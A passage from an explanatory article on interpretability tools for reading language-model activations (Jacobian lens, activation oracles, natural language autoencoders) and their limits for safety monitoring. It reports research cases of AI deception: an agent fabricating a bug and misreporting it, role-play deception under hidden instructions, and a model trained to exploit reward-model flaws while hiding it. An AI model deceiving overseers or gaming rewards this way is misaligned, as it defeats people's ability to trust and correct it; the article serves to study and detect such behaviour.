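and the lens uses this average in both contexts.

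| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the activation along the direction | 1 | 1 |
| Actual effect on the logit of "fake" | 2 | 0 |
| Lens score for "fake" | 1 | 1 |

The score is too low in A and too high in B. If the activation in B had size 3, its score would be 3, so the highest score would come from the context where the state does nothing to make the model say "fake". The direction might have no effect in B, or it might serve some other purpose, and the lens score would be the same either way. A high score for "fake" combines how strongly the direction is active in this run with a generalisation about what such states do in other contexts.

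Averaging can also hide an effect. If the direction raised the logit by 2 in context A and lowered it by 2 in context B, the average would be zero, and the lens would never list "fake" for a direction that mattered in both. Ostrow and colleagues work out which directions survive. For a direction v of length 1,

size of J · v = a(v) × ρτ(v) × ρc(v)

where a is the average size of the direction's effect, ρτ measures how well the effects agree across later positions, and ρc measures how well they agree across contexts. Both measures of agreement run from 0 to 1. In the example with +2 and −2, a is 2 and ρc is 0, so nothing survives. In the original example, with 2 and 0, a is 1 and ρc is 1, because an effect of zero does not conflict with an effect of 2. Even a direction with perfect agreement by this measure can do nothing in a particular context.

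The formula implies that the lens favours information that a model treats similarly wherever it appears and that changes slowly through a text. The lens should therefore pick up a document's topic more readily than the grammatical type of the current word. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" hinders the lens, because the same activation then has to lead to different words. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on four open models and found that the directions the lens picks out scored higher than random directions on all three factors. They also found that the average Jacobian can look unlike any of the individual Jacobians used to compute it.

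### Changing the text behind the lens

If the labels come from other texts, different texts should produce different labels for the same activation. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, tested this by building one Jacobian lens from English web pages and another from Chinese ones. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK and applied both lenses to the same activation. The English lens gave "London", and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦 (London).

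Across 80 prompts, the two lenses gave different top words 51 to 80% of the time in Qwen and 64 to 100% of the time in Ministral-3-8B, depending on the layer. Rebuilding Ministral's lens from new text in the same language changed the top word on only 1 to 10% of prompts. Similarly, Anthropic had found that its lens outperformed the other two with as few as ten prompts and improved only modestly with more. The labels therefore depend more on the kind of text used to build the lens than on the particular sample of that text.

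When Sonnet 4.5 answered a question in Chinese, the Jacobian lens gave English words in the middle layers, and Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations* suggests that the model "in some sense" thinks in English. He and colleagues reply that the language of these words cannot establish which language the model computes in, since it can be determined by the text used to build the lens.

Many of the differences between the English and Chinese lenses were only differences of wording. The researchers broke the rows of the unembedding matrix into features that many words share. When the two lenses gave different top words, the same feature contributed most to both in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. For example, one activation was related to London under both lenses. In the remaining cases, the lenses may have differed in more than language.

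He and colleagues suggest a similar test for safety work, in which researchers would vary how often the text used to build the lens discusses oversight and check whether apparent signs that a model recognises it is being tested change too. Researchers could also vary the text to test the "fake" reading in the credit card case. If a lens built mostly from fiction gave "fictional" for the same activation, it would be hard to insist that the activation was about fraud.

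### What a list of tokens leaves out

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can identify only what a single token can express. In *Verbalizable Representations*, blackmail appears as "black" and photosynthesis as "phot". "Prompt injection", the term for hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, appears as two separate words that a reader has to put together.

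Anthropic tried to fix this with a "template lens". Claude wrote short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words, and for each word the researchers averaged the model's activations just before it. The lens worked about as well for four-token words as for one-token words, but it sometimes jumped ahead to the final answer, as the tuned lens does. This is not very surprising, since its directions come from moments when the model is about to say the word.

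A single token can also have several meanings. "Bug" has one row in the unembedding matrix, whether the subject is insects or software. He et al. recovered the intended sense of ambiguous words by looking at which features contributed to each word's score, with about 90% accuracy on 20 words in a small Qwen model. The word on the list doesn't show which sense is meant. "Fake" is ambiguous too, since it might refer to what the model is about to do in the credit card case and to what someone is doing to the model in the safety tests.

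A list also has no grammar, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them, or whether it does. The words on the list also don't each stand for a separate thought. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", its list included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal words filled the list, including some the model had not read yet. The researchers concluded that the model was representing the category of animals through the words that belong to it.

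The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so many different combinations of word directions add up to the same activation. Anthropic's researchers narrow the choice by looking for a combination of at most about 25 word directions with positive weights. They call the set of activations that such combinations can form the J-space. The best combination typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, so this method leaves out most of what the model computes.

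The meaning of the list also changes with depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for AI safety, puts the useful range for Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92% of the way through the model. Above this range, the lens gives the next word. For example, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the lens gave present content ("orange") in the middle layers and the next piece of text ("edly") in the last few.

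In layers below the useful range, the lists are mostly noise. *Verbalizable Representations* does not settle whether early layers lack content that the model could put into words or hold it in a form the lens cannot decode. Yan and colleagues found that the lens's mathematical errors are largest in early layers, where the most computation remains. This makes the second explanation more plausible but does not show that the content exists. A blank or meaningless list from an early layer is therefore not evidence that the layer lacks such content.

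### From a disposition to current reasoning

In its account of the method, *Verbalizable Representations* uses the phrase "disposed to make the model say", which describes what the formula calculates. The introduction goes further and says the listed words name the concepts that the model is "currently reasoning with", which is a claim about the model's present content.

Other accounts also move between the two. The heading in *Understanding AI from the Inside* refers to decoding "computational dispositions", while the text below it says the lens aims to answer "what the model is internally computing". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the public announcement of the work, opens with the brain activity that people have access to, such as an image that pops into someone's head or a deliberate plan about where to go shopping. These things happen in a person at a particular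 moment, so a reader will naturally expect the lens to show the same in a model.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens to find what a direction "disposes the model to say". Researchers can calculate a direction that the model has never produced as an activation, and the lens will still give a list of words for it. The list alone therefore cannot show what the model is doing.

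The two descriptions are likely to agree much of the time. The invited review uses the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models seem to retrieve facts about Jordan as soon as they process his name, before the rest of the sentence determines which facts are needed. Many later computations might need "basketball", so it makes sense for the model to store the idea in a consistent direction that all of them can use. Some of those computations lead the model to output "basketball", so the average effect on that word should point roughly to the direction in which the model stores the idea.

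If that is right, a disposition to say a word is a useful clue to what the model has represented, but a weaker clue to what it is reasoning with. For example, the model also looks up "Chicago" when it reaches Jordan's name. Both "Chicago" and his sport could lead to words later, but the model may not use "Chicago" when it names the sport.

To show that a model is currently reasoning with a concept, researchers would first need some evidence that the label fits this activation. They could compare the reading with readings from similar prompts where the concept should be absent, and check that it persists when the lens is built from different text. They would then need evidence that the model uses the concept on this run. The most direct measurement is the run's own Jacobian, unaveraged. In the toy example, it would be 2 in context A and 0 in context B, a difference the average hides.

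Even that is not conclusive, because a derivative describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose increasing an activation raises a logit until the activation reaches size 0.5, and has no effect above that. At size 1, the derivative is zero, yet removing the activation would lower the logit. A stronger test is to remove or replace the activation during the run and see what changes.

If removing the "fake" direction only makes the model less likely to say "fake", researchers have confirmed the tendency to say the word, which the lens was built to find. The removal would have to change the credit card function to support the claim that the model was reasoning about fakery as it wrote the code.

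## Does the model use what the Jacobian lens shows?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports many tests in which researchers altered a word's direction during a run and checked whether the model's conclusions changed. Most use questions with a known hidden step, so the researchers can predict the model's answer if it uses the altered step.

### Swapping one concept for another

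Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers the lens lists "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model was using it, the researchers exchanged the amount of the activation h that lay along the "spider" direction with the amount along the "ant" direction. If V is a matrix with these two directions as its columns, the calculation is

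c = V⁺ · h

h′ = h + V · (c with its two entries exchanged − c)

Multiplying the activation h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of the two directions that together come closest to reproducing h. If these were 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap would make them 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same.

After the researchers made this change at every token position, the model's top answer was "6". A tendency to say "ant" can't explain that answer, because later layers had to treat the altered activation as representing an ant and then find how many legs an ant has.

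Other successful swaps confirm only the model's disposition to say a word. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it, replacing "soccer" with "rugby" made it answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's top five outputs 88% of the time.

Like the spider swap, other swaps affected a later step. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet about a soldier marching into the night with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

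In another test, the model read a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and was told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to answer with one letter, repeating its last choice if happy and switching if sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping them reversed the answer in both versions.

Anthropic's researchers measured how often this works by writing 50 factual prompts with one unspoken step and swapping that step for a random alternative of the same type. The answer that fitted the alternative became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the successful trials, the model was evidently using the concept the lens had identified. The failures are harder to interpret because the direction for a single token may capture only part of how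 the model represents a concept.

The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. When the researchers exchanged France for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent, depending on the question. They tried 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, and 76 succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes to 101.

Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked and none of the 48 number swaps did. Before the swap, countries were also strongly active along their lens directions, while number words were only weakly active. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the words for them.

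### Did the swap smuggle in the answer?

The "spider" direction could overlap with the "8" direction, and the "ant" direction with the "6" direction. Swapping the animals would then insert the new answer directly, and the model would not need to look up how many legs the animal has.

*Verbalizable Representations* tests this by swapping either the hidden steps or the answers at different depths. Swapping the hidden steps took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. If swapping the hidden steps worked only by inserting an answer, both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers. The result suggests that the model uses the hidden step before it has worked out the answer.

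Asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 computes 21, then 42, then 49. When researchers swapped 21 for 63 in the model's internal representations, it answered 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they swapped 42 for 63 instead, it answered 70, which is 63 + 7. The model must have carried out the remaining steps on 63, because an answer stored in the "63" direction could not explain both results.

But the lens also showed "seventeen" in this calculation, and swapping 17 for another number had essentially no effect. The first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. So even within one calculation, only some of the numbers the lens lists affect the answer when changed.

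It is also possible that the lens directions work only because they stand in for some larger representation that the model actually uses. To check, the researchers found directions for the hidden steps without using the lens. For example, to find the direction for China, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the hidden steps. They split each direction into a J-space part, made from at most 25 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance.

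Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, about the same as swapping the lens directions themselves (60%). Swapping the much larger remainders changed it as expected 28% of the time. When the researchers repeated this second swap but held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. So most of the remainders' effect came from later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space.

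This is the paper's best evidence that the lens finds what the model uses in this kind of reasoning. It also means a direction can detect "China" well even though most of that direction has little effect on the answer.

### Present but unused, and used but absent

The experiments so far used questions that require a hidden step. Anthropic's researchers also looked at tasks that depend on the same information but might not need the J-space. In these tasks, the words in the lens did not match the information the model used.

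The researchers started with short passages in Spanish and other languages. No passage named the language it was written in. For each passage, the model had to do one of four things: name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped that name for another language's across the tokens of the question.

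In a second experiment, the model read text with fixed-width lines. It had to state how many characters a line contained, give the first letter of that number, or continue the text and break the line in the right place. The swap replaced any number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, at every position.

| Task | Is the relevant word in the lens? | Does the swap change the output? |
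|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Yes, "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Yes | Yes, "Hola" becomes "Bonjour" |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Yes | No, it continues in Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | No, it still answers "Yes" |
| State the line width | Yes | Yes, "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of the width | Yes | Yes, "F" becomes "S" |
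| Continue the text and break the line | No | No, it breaks in the same place |

These results held across eight passages for language and eleven for line width. When the model names the language or translates "hello", the activation carries the information and the model uses it. Both tasks therefore belong in the upper left of the earlier table, and an occurrent reading is justified for both. The first-letter task is an especially good case because the model used a number that it never had to write.

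When the model continues the Spanish passage, the lens shows the word "Spanish", but the model apparently doesn't use that representation to write the continuation. Since it still continues in Spanish, it must be getting information about the language from somewhere else. Someone who read "Spanish" in the lens would be right about the passage and about what the model could report, but wrong to conclude that this representation was producing the Spanish text.

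The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model could still have continued in Spanish by using the lens's "Spanish" direction in the passage. The swap shows that naming the language and continuing the passage depend on different things, but it doesn't rule out that the continuation used the J-space somewhere.

The line-width experiment avoids this problem. When the model only had to continue the text, number words were absent from the lens output in the example above and nearly absent in the others, yet the model still broke its lines in roughly the right place. Earlier research had already found line length in model activations by other means, so the count was there in a form that the Jacobian lens does not translate into words. If the lens were the only decoder available, this result would belong in the lower left of the table, where the model uses information that no decoder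 finds.

The number also appeared in the lens once the question required it. The question came before the text, so it could affect how the model processed every line. As with Martin's electro-fink, testing for the disposition may create it. A researcher who asked for the line width and then saw "forty-six" in the lens could not conclude that the number had been available in words when nobody asked.

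Instructions can also put a word in the lens without changing much else. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. A separate measure of the programming language, which excluded the J-space part, barely changed, although it did change when the code really was Python. The model could therefore have "python" in its J-space while other parts of its activations still represented JavaScript. Similarly, "fake" in a lens reading might reflect something the model is imagining or considering rather than its assessment of the code.

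In another experiment, a word's direction helped the model avoid saying that word. Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it in earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it roughly five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. The fivefold increase is an average over 63 such items, and removing the direction for another concept of the same type had a significantly smaller effect.

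In the earlier layers, the model seems to use the "France" direction to rule that answer out, and needs it in order to say something else.

### Removing the J-space

Anthropic's researchers also tested what depends on the J-space more generally, rather than on one swapped concept. They removed the ten most active lens directions at each token position across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from saying what it was about to say. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks, using wider bands of layers for stronger ablations.

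Even the strongest ablation had almost no effect on five tasks: answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The ablated Sonnet did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on seven others: decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating, writing sonnets and answering the two-step factual questions. Its accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero.

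The last two tasks used the same school maths problems. The ablation reduced the model's performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that when the model writes down the steps, it doesn't have to hold them internally.

*Verbalizable Representations* interprets the overall pattern as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but the kind of output each task requires might also matter. In the five unaffected tasks, the model chooses an option, applies a label or copies part of a passage, while in most of the impaired ones it has to produce new words. Removing directions that promote words might make writing harder in general. The maths results count against this, since the model was more robust when it had more to write, and so do the two-step questions, which have short answers. But trivia questions often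 need only one fact, so it isn't obvious why they should depend on flexible reasoning. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

On ordinary text, the ablation usually did not change the model's next prediction. The exceptions included words that depended on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In these cases the model still wrote fluently, but its prediction became more generic.

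For someone monitoring a model, the unaffected tasks matter as much as the impaired ones. If training has made a kind of cheating automatic, the cheating might not depend on any word the lens shows.

### Training what the model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, changing what it would say about a situation might also change what it does when nobody asks about it. Anthropic's researchers tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

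The researchers began with ten thousand tasks and had Haiku 4.5 work on each until they interrupted it at a random point with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Another copy of Haiku, with access to twenty principles from Anthropic's written constitution for its models, wrote a reflection to serve as the answer. The researchers then removed the principles and trained Haiku to produce the reflection. They did not train it on any of the actions in the task.

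After training, the researchers tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, the model took over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. The model then had to write the agent's progress report. A grader scored each report from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. In a second test, the model played professional roles with hidden instructions to mislead the user, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

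After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens before the model began its answer. Removing 176 of the directions for such words raised the trained model's score on the bug reports from 0.07 to 0.22, close to its score before training. The same removal left the untrained model's score at 0.25, so the removal doesn't make just any model less honest.

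The role-play results are less clear. Removing 63 such directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the change may therefore be a general effect of removing words about honesty.

The training results show that a model's verbal dispositions and its behaviour can change together, and the ablation gives some reason to think that the new words help cause the new behaviour. Neither result shows that every word in the lens helps cause what the model is doing. Training introduced these words, and the researchers had to remove them to test whether they mattered.

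### Replications and outside reviews

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they broadly accept that the lens finds representations with a special role, but they differ on how much else the evidence supports. The collection includes the review by Neel Nanda discussed earlier. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

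Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps and that the lens gives partial access to it. He finds the swaps more persuasive than the lists of words, and sees no good alternative explanation for the results on rhyme, repeated choices and arithmetic. He finds reflection training weaker evidence about the lens, because various theories of how language models work could have motivated it.

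He and two colleagues also tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens built from 25 prompts. The tests on multilingual prompts and typos worked. Swapping the word that the model was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda says this could be because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model.

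Swapping the hidden step in two-step factual questions seemed at first to work weakly. But swapping the final answer always worked better, so the researchers could not rule out that the direction for the hidden step already contained part of the answer, a possibility they had ruled out for Claude. If the "France" direction contains something of "Paris", swapping France could change the capital without the model ever reasoning from country to capital. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related.

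This replication is partial, because two of the three Claude results that Nanda finds hardest to explain away did not appear on Qwen. The multilingual results did replicate, but he considers them only mildly interesting, since words for the same thing in different languages may have similar directions anyway. For now, the best evidence that models reason with what the lens shows comes from Anthropic's tests on its own models.

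Nanda and his colleagues discovered that the lens showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean" when Qwen processed an ambiguous sentence, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Pushing the activations away from these phrases made the model less likely to recognise such puns, but removing the phrases had little effect. It is therefore unclear whether the model normally relies on them or the push disrupted something else.

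In a separate test on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. The author, who describes himself as a beginner, checked how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. It was also better at predicting the next few tokens after that, and building the Jacobian lens from more text did not help.

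This result provides little evidence about whether a model uses the concepts in the lens. The Jacobian lens had predicted the next token poorly on Claude too, and the GPT-2 test did not include a search for hidden steps or any swaps. The models had at most 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the poor predictions of later tokens also count slightly against the dispositional reading, since one might expect the lens to have some advantage there.

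Someone else reported testing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that sometimes followed hints without mentioning them. A detector based on the lens scored 0.746 at identifying these cases, and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance. The lens picked up something related to a hint the model had used, but it did not clearly improve on reading the transcript.

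Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists in the collection, are more enthusiastic. They helped develop the theory that inspired Anthropic's work. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes through a "global workspace". Dehaene and Naccache see a close parallel between this workspace and the J-space, but they point out that a transformer lacks a body, lasting memories of events and the brain's feedback loops.

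They also suggested tests from research on people, one of which led to the experiment on naming and avoiding France. Another tests whether the J-space helps a model connect things across a gap. It uses sequences in which the first word determines the last, such as "violin" and "river", with other words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at completing sequences with longer gaps but not those with no gap. This again suggests that the model uses the J-space for some tasks but doesn't need it for simpler ones.

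The philosopher Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, writing in the same collection, accept that Claude has a set of representations it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The representations might instead become available in several unrelated ways, some used for arithmetic, for example, and others for creative writing.

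One of Anthropic's arguments for a shared workspace is that the model's layers amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. Butlin and his colleagues point out that the lens may favour influential directions by design, since it selects directions that affect the output. They would find the argument more convincing if the same parts of the model carried most of the J-space's contents accurately, but they consider the current evidence for this inconclusive.

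The disagreement matters most when a suspicious word is missing from the lens's output. A successful swap can show that the model used "spider" on one run, whether or not there is a single workspace. But to infer from the absence of "fake" that a model is not reasoning about fakery, a researcher would need to know that such reasoning must pass through the J-space and that the lens would detect it there.

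## Do written descriptions of activations report what is there?

In the credit card case, the lens didn't show whether "fake" referred to something the model was about to do or something it was checking for. A full sentence could make that clear. Several tools now turn an activation into sentences, and they all use a language model to write them. The results are much easier to read, but this method adds a source of error, because a language model can write something plausible about almost anything.

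### Asking questions about an activation

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, needs no training if the same model produces the activation and describes it. Researchers run the model on some text, copy the activation at the last token and insert it into a second run with a prompt such as "The name of the city is". If the model continues with "Paris", they conclude that the activation carried information about Paris. *LatentQA* added training on activations paired with questions and answers, so that researchers could ask open-ended questions about an activation.

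Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a wider range of tasks. Their oracles learned from about a million examples, which involved answering questions about a chatbot's standing instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. To show the oracle an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, rescaled to the same length as h:

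h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had not learned the secret words and the prompts did not contain them, so the activations must have carried some information about the words. But the prompts tried to get the model to reveal its secret, so the word may have become active only because the prompts asked for it.

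Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little information. The question can also hint at an answer, so an oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian can respond plausibly without getting much from the activation.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one that compresses a model's activations into English text without needing to be asked a question about them.

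The researchers run a target model on some text and take the activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with h in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a description z, which consists of four or five short passages. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads z without seeing h or the original text, and produces a guess ĥ at the activation. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the two:

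L = mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report this as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. Regression doesn't work for the verbalizer, because it outputs words, which can't be changed by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. The verbalizer writes descriptions, each description gets a higher reward when its reconstruction error is lower, and training makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

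A verbalizer that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after being asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" where each text stopped. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstruction loss itself does not require the descriptions to be readable or true, but a penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style helps keep them readable.

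### What a good reconstruction shows

The reconstructor's only input is the description. If its outputs distinguish one activation from another, the description must contain information about that activation, which the verbalizer could only have got from h. Good reconstruction is therefore evidence about a state the model computed on this run. It supports an occurrent reading better than a Jacobian lens score does, because that score depends on what similar activations tend to make the model say.

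But a description can identify an activation without being accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards only identification. For example, when the target model read a text about Korean historical records, the description named a particular source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text had not mentioned. The name could still have helped the reconstructor, because activations for texts about the Joseon dynasty are probably similar.

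Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much individual claims matter by deleting them from descriptions. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims in a given description were true.

The reconstruction score also doesn't measure whether a description identifies what the model used. In the earlier experiment with Spanish passages, the model did not appear to use the lens's "Spanish" direction to continue the text. An autoencoder could mention Spanish and score well whether or not the model used that direction, because the score only compares vectors.

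An autoencoder will even describe a vector that no model has computed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations to make analogies of the form king − man + woman. The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

### Activation, describer or prompt?

Suppose a target model reads a sentence about Paris and the description of its activation mentions France. The target model may have retrieved "France", so that the activation contains it. Or the describing model may have recognised Paris and added "France" from its own knowledge. It may also have recovered part of the original sentence from the activation and inferred the country from other words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this last possibility, text inversion, makes oracles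 hard to evaluate.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these methods find anything beyond what the prompt already provides. It used six kinds of factual question from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder trained on the LatentQA data averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when it received the original text and the question but no activations. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did better than either method, at 68% compared with 61% for the LatentQA decoder and 27% for Patchscopes.

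They then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the rebuilt text. This method scored 82% on currencies, compared with 79% for the decoder, and 76% on athletes' sports, compared with 84%. A decoder could therefore do well on this benchmark by recovering the prompt and answering the question itself.

Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by fine-tuning only the target model on biographies of invented people. When the details fitted stereotypes associated with the names, the decoder identified the person's country 72% of the time. Shuffling the details among the people reduced this to 3%. When both the names and the details were fantasy, the decoder scored zero on every question.

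They also tried the reverse, teaching the fantasy facts to the decoder but not to the target model. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, since the target model did not know the answers. The actual decoder scored 12% to 45%, depending on the question. Lucky guesses may account for some of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but the decoder could evidently add its own knowledge.

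Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own version of the data. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for models without the training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had not learned the biographies, so these results are good evidence that they can get at least some information from the activations.

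The low scores are harder to interpret. The target model processed only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", which did not require it to retrieve her favourite food. The oracle may have missed a fact that was in the activation, or the fact may have been only in the model's weights.

A later test gives better evidence that descriptions can reveal more than a model can report from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of bloggers, the period in which books were written and the native language of essay writers. They gave it either the text or autoencoder descriptions of four to eight of its own activations. Across 32 ways of asking each question, Qwen was almost always more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

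The descriptions beat the whole text, so they probably did more than repeat parts of it. Qwen had apparently picked up clues that it could not report when asked. The verbalizer's training might also have made it better than Qwen at drawing such inferences. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a more capable reader could use.

The describer's knowledge complicates one of the autoencoder's most impressive results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on fake documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Researchers had then trained this version to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditing agent found this hidden motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder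 and in less than 3% without it.

Some descriptions named the Oxford study, even for general prompts. But the researchers had made the verbalizer from the same version of Haiku, so its weights also contained information from the fake documents, and the mentions of the study may have come from those weights rather than from the activations. The descriptions can still help an auditor find out what the model has learned, but they don't establish that the model was thinking about the study when it suggested a recipe.

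### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations for false claims, which they call confabulations, by comparing the claims with the original texts. Claims about a text's theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes rather than rely on single sentences.

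These checks work only for claims about the text. A claim that the model suspects something can't be compared with any passage, and the accuracy of other claims is only indirect evidence for it.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. But a separate model, given only the descriptions, answered classification questions about the text with 79 to 86% accuracy. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but offered several different false names.

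The figures for unsupported claims probably overstate how many of the claims are false, because a claim that accurately reports something the model inferred would still count as unsupported if the text did not state or imply it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also cite earlier work in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but produced descriptions that differed in plausibility.

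Part of the problem may be that the reward gives no credit for some useful information. Suppose a description narrows the possibilities to two activations that point in opposite directions. Their average is zero, so the reconstructor can't make a better guess, and the description earns no extra reward. Lek and colleagues instead give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and reward descriptions that help it remove the noise. For Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%.

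Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims directly. Doing this briefly at the end of training made descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague. They also found that, as training continued, descriptions first got better and then got worse at revealing a book's period and how the model was solving maths problems, even as reconstruction kept improving.

### Did the model suspect a test?

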